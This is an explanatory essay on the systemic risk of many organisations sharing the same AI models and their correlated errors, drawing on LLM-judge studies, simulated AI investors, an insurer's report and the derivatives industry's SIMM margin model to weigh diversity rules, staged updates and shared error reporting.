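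Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. He converts the average correlation between judges, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

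9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. The human annotators were worth between four and six across three datasets, so people share errors too, though less. The test included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

### AI investors in a simulated run

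Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when one person's action gives others a reason to do the same. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated this with AI investors who had to decide whether to sell their shares in a mutual fund. An investor who stays while too many others leave may get nothing, as may a depositor in a bank run.

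The economists compared two kinds of AI. Q-learning programs score each possible action and adjust the scores by trial and error, while language models reason from a written description of the situation. The Q-learning investors all learned to be too cautious, selling even when the fund was healthy enough to survive everybody leaving. During training they had sometimes stayed and lost everything, which lowered the score for staying. Selling always paid a little, so they settled on it.

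The language models never sold when the fund was strong. When its condition was middling, some sold and others stayed, even though they were identical copies with the same instructions. Economic theory allows both outcomes in that range, and the copies formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each copy got its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs moved closer together and they acted alike.

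Sharing a model therefore doesn't guarantee that its users will act alike. But this was a simple game with invented payoffs, and the prompts real investors write will differ much more than these did. The most alarming result came from Q-learning, which is not a foundation model, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude and more relevant to trading firms that train their own programs.

### Concentration without correlation, and the reverse

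*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption reaches them all. Correlation means that apparently separate systems share data, design or decision logic and go wrong in similar ways. Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that correlated failures need no common provider or outage. They may first show up as claims, complaints or lawsuits at organisations with no obvious connection.

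Insurers have good reason to care whether their customers share a weakness. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it will usually pay between $4 million and $16 million. If one shared weakness triggers every claim, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average payout is $10 million in both cases, but the insurer may not survive having to pay $1 billion.

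The report draws on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the report doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The report is a careful account of what people in the insurance business worry about, but the experiments on models are better evidence that the overlap exists.

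Continuity rules are aimed at concentration and do very little about errors that many users share. A second data centre runs the same weights and gives the same wrong answer, and meeting a two-hour recovery target restores the same model with the same mistake. Even the hourly quality tests that could catch a fault like Claude's in 2025 only detect drops below the model's normal score. They would miss a mistake the model has made since its release, because the normal score already includes it.

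### The margin model that derivatives dealers share

Finance has a very close parallel in the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM). Rules that began to apply in 2016 require large firms to exchange initial margin when they trade derivatives with each other without a clearing house. Two firms using their own models would often disagree about the amount, so ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, developed SIMM, which it owns and licenses to firms.

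Each firm calculates how much its trades with a partner would lose if particular prices and rates moved slightly. It multiplies these figures by risk weights that ISDA publishes, then combines the results using published correlations. If a portfolio loses $100,000 for every 0.01-percentage-point rise in an interest rate, and the risk weight for that rate is 50, the margin is $5 million. If the weight should have been 60, every firm with that exposure holds a sixth less margin than it should.

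The margin is meant to cover ten-day losses in 99% of cases. Firms backtest it by comparing the margin on each portfolio with what that portfolio would have lost over many past ten-day periods. In 250 periods, the loss should exceed the margin two or three times. Ten times would suggest that the margin is too low, although the periods overlap, so one week of sharp price moves can cause several of the ten.

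A firm that finds a significant shortfall reports it to ISDA and can agree on extra margin with its trading partner. ISDA collects results every quarter, and if many firms have the same problem, it can change the model for everyone. It also recalibrates the model's weights twice a year, using market data from three recent years and one year of severe stress. Until 2025 it did this once a year, with an extra update in 2023.

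American firms need a regulator's approval to use the model, and a 2024 EU law requires the European Banking Authority to validate it centrally. Each firm is still responsible for having enough margin, even when the shared model's figure is too low.

Weights based on past data lag behind when markets suddenly become more volatile, and they lag for all the model's users at the same time. The firms that help govern the model have a reason to prefer low margin requirements, because they have to post margin. But they also receive it, so they could lose money if the requirements are too low.

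| Part of SIMM's governance | Could it work for a widely used AI model? |
| --- | --- |
| One owner answers for each version | Yes, because the provider already controls the versions |
| Every user tests the model on its own cases | Yes, where the right answer eventually becomes known |
| Users report shortfalls to one body | Yes, if they agree on what counts as an error |
| Users add a local correction | Yes, for example human review of a type of case that the model handles badly |
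| The owner recalibrates on a schedule | Partly, because retraining can fix one error and introduce others |
| A public authority validates the model | Only for particular tasks, because nobody can check every use |

### Errors that no price reveals

SIMM's governance works because market prices show how much a portfolio lost within days. Some AI errors are nearly as easy to measure. A bank usually learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, and a programmer can test code by running it. But when a model advises a patient not to see a doctor or writes a misleading letter to a tenant, there may never be a record of the right answer.

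Sharing a model can also prevent users from seeing its mistakes. If one lender wrongly rejects an applicant and another lender, using a different model, accepts her, her repayments show that the first lender was wrong. But when every lender uses the same model, they all reject her, so there are no repayments and the error doesn't appear in the model's record.

Users can create some of the missing evidence. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, and a hospital could send a random sample of the model's answers to a specialist. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers who check 2,000 will find about 20 errors, give or take nine. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate the overall error rate, but far too small to reliably find an error that affects one patient in 10,000.

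Another method doesn't require the tester to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because the statements can't both be true. An authority could run thousands of such pairs cheaply. But the method misses consistent errors. If both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, the tester can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

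### What the European committee proposes

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) make the fullest policy case in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board. They list eleven features of AI that could worsen financial crises and rank the widespread use of similar models third. They propose that regulators adjust banks' capital and liquidity requirements and strengthen circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

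Circuit breakers would suit the simulated run quite well, because a pause gives people time to find out whether the fund is really in trouble. Capital helps a bank survive losses from a shared mistake, but it does not help customers who were wrongly refused a loan. Hospitals have no comparable buffer. In a later policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues themselves say that model uniformity may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework".

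They also suggest that AI providers should have "skin in the game", so that providers lose money when their models do harm. They add that the law would first have to settle who is responsible when an AI system contributes to harm. Liability would give a provider a reason to look for errors that no single customer can see. But if one error costs five million people $2,000 each, the provider owes $10 billion at once, which could bankrupt it. The liability would therefore need a limit, or a reserve behind it.

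### What a diversity requirement would achieve

An authority could require users to spread their work over models from different developers, but the evidence that this alone would reduce shared errors is weak. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families and found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, which are simple programs that read a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. They may not match what the models would write.

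The formula shows why the gain is so small. If two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the more distinctive model is wrong on 25%, shared errors rise back to 9.5%, so a slightly worse model can cancel most of the benefit of the lower correlation.

The best argument against diversity requirements is that a single better model may cause less harm in total. Suppose model A is wrong on 4% of decisions and model B on 6%, and users make a million decisions a year. If everyone uses A, there are 40,000 mistakes, and a rule that moves half the work to B raises that to 50,000. Those 10,000 extra mistakes would be hard to defend for a task such as reading scans, where each mistake hurts one patient and the harms simply add up.

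The experiments mostly support this argument. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best people when they used the newest model from each developer, although those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. When all firms shared one model, applicants who got a job tended to get one they preferred, because those it ranked highly could choose between several offers. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model, and in Kohli's tests the best judge did at least as well as the whole panel. But firms in the simulation did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, so the case for uniformity depends on choosing a good one.

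With the same two models, the conclusion changes when a person needs only one acceptance. Suppose two lenders wrongly reject good applicants at these rates. If both use A, and it always gives the same answer for the same applicant, 4% of good applicants get no loan from either. If one lender uses B instead, and the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, the share falls to about 2.6%, even though B is the worse model. Diversity is also worth some sacrifice when reactions reinforce each other, as in a run.

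An official should therefore require diversity only for particular uses. The requirement also has to apply across firms. If every lender uses both models A and B and rejects anyone whom either model rejects, each lender is diversified, but applicants are worse off than if each lender used only one of the models. The authority should also test whether the permitted models fail on different cases, since having different developers is poor evidence that they do.

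### Checks, staged updates and shared reports

A second language model is a convenient check but an imperfect one, for the reasons above, and a check that works differently is often better. For example, a hospital can compare every dose that a model recommends with a table of maximum doses. The table can't show whether the patient needs the drug, but it doesn't share the model's training data. If it catches half of the errors that two models both miss, whatever their cause, a figure like the insurer's 6% in the first example would fall to 3%. The hospital probably has the table already, so the added cost is small.

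Staged updates limit how many people a new error can reach. The provider gives a new version to 1% of users, waits, and then extends it to more. The Zurich report cites a faulty security update, unrelated to AI, that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024. The fault appeared almost immediately, so a first stage of 1% might have confined it to about 85,000 machines. SIMM can't be updated in stages because two trading partners need the same version to agree on the margin, but most AI users don't need to share a version.

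Releasing updates in stages catches only errors that appear quickly. A lending model's mistakes may take a year to show up as defaults, and no provider will wait a year between stages. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

Shared reporting is probably the most useful practice to borrow from SIMM for slow and rare errors. Suppose a model recommends too high a dose for a certain group of kidney patients, and 50 hospitals each notice two cases a year. At each hospital this looks like bad luck. A body that receives all 100 reports can see the pattern, have the provider investigate, and warn every hospital that uses the model, including those that have noticed nothing.

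Each report should give the model version, the task, the wrong answer, the right one and how the user found the error. Hospitals will hesitate to report mistakes that patients could sue over, so the law might have to keep the reports out of court while leaving patients free to use other evidence. The body should delay publishing errors that criminals could exploit, such as a type of fraud that every bank's model misses. It could also ask liability insurers for reports, because they see claims from many organisations that never talk to one another.
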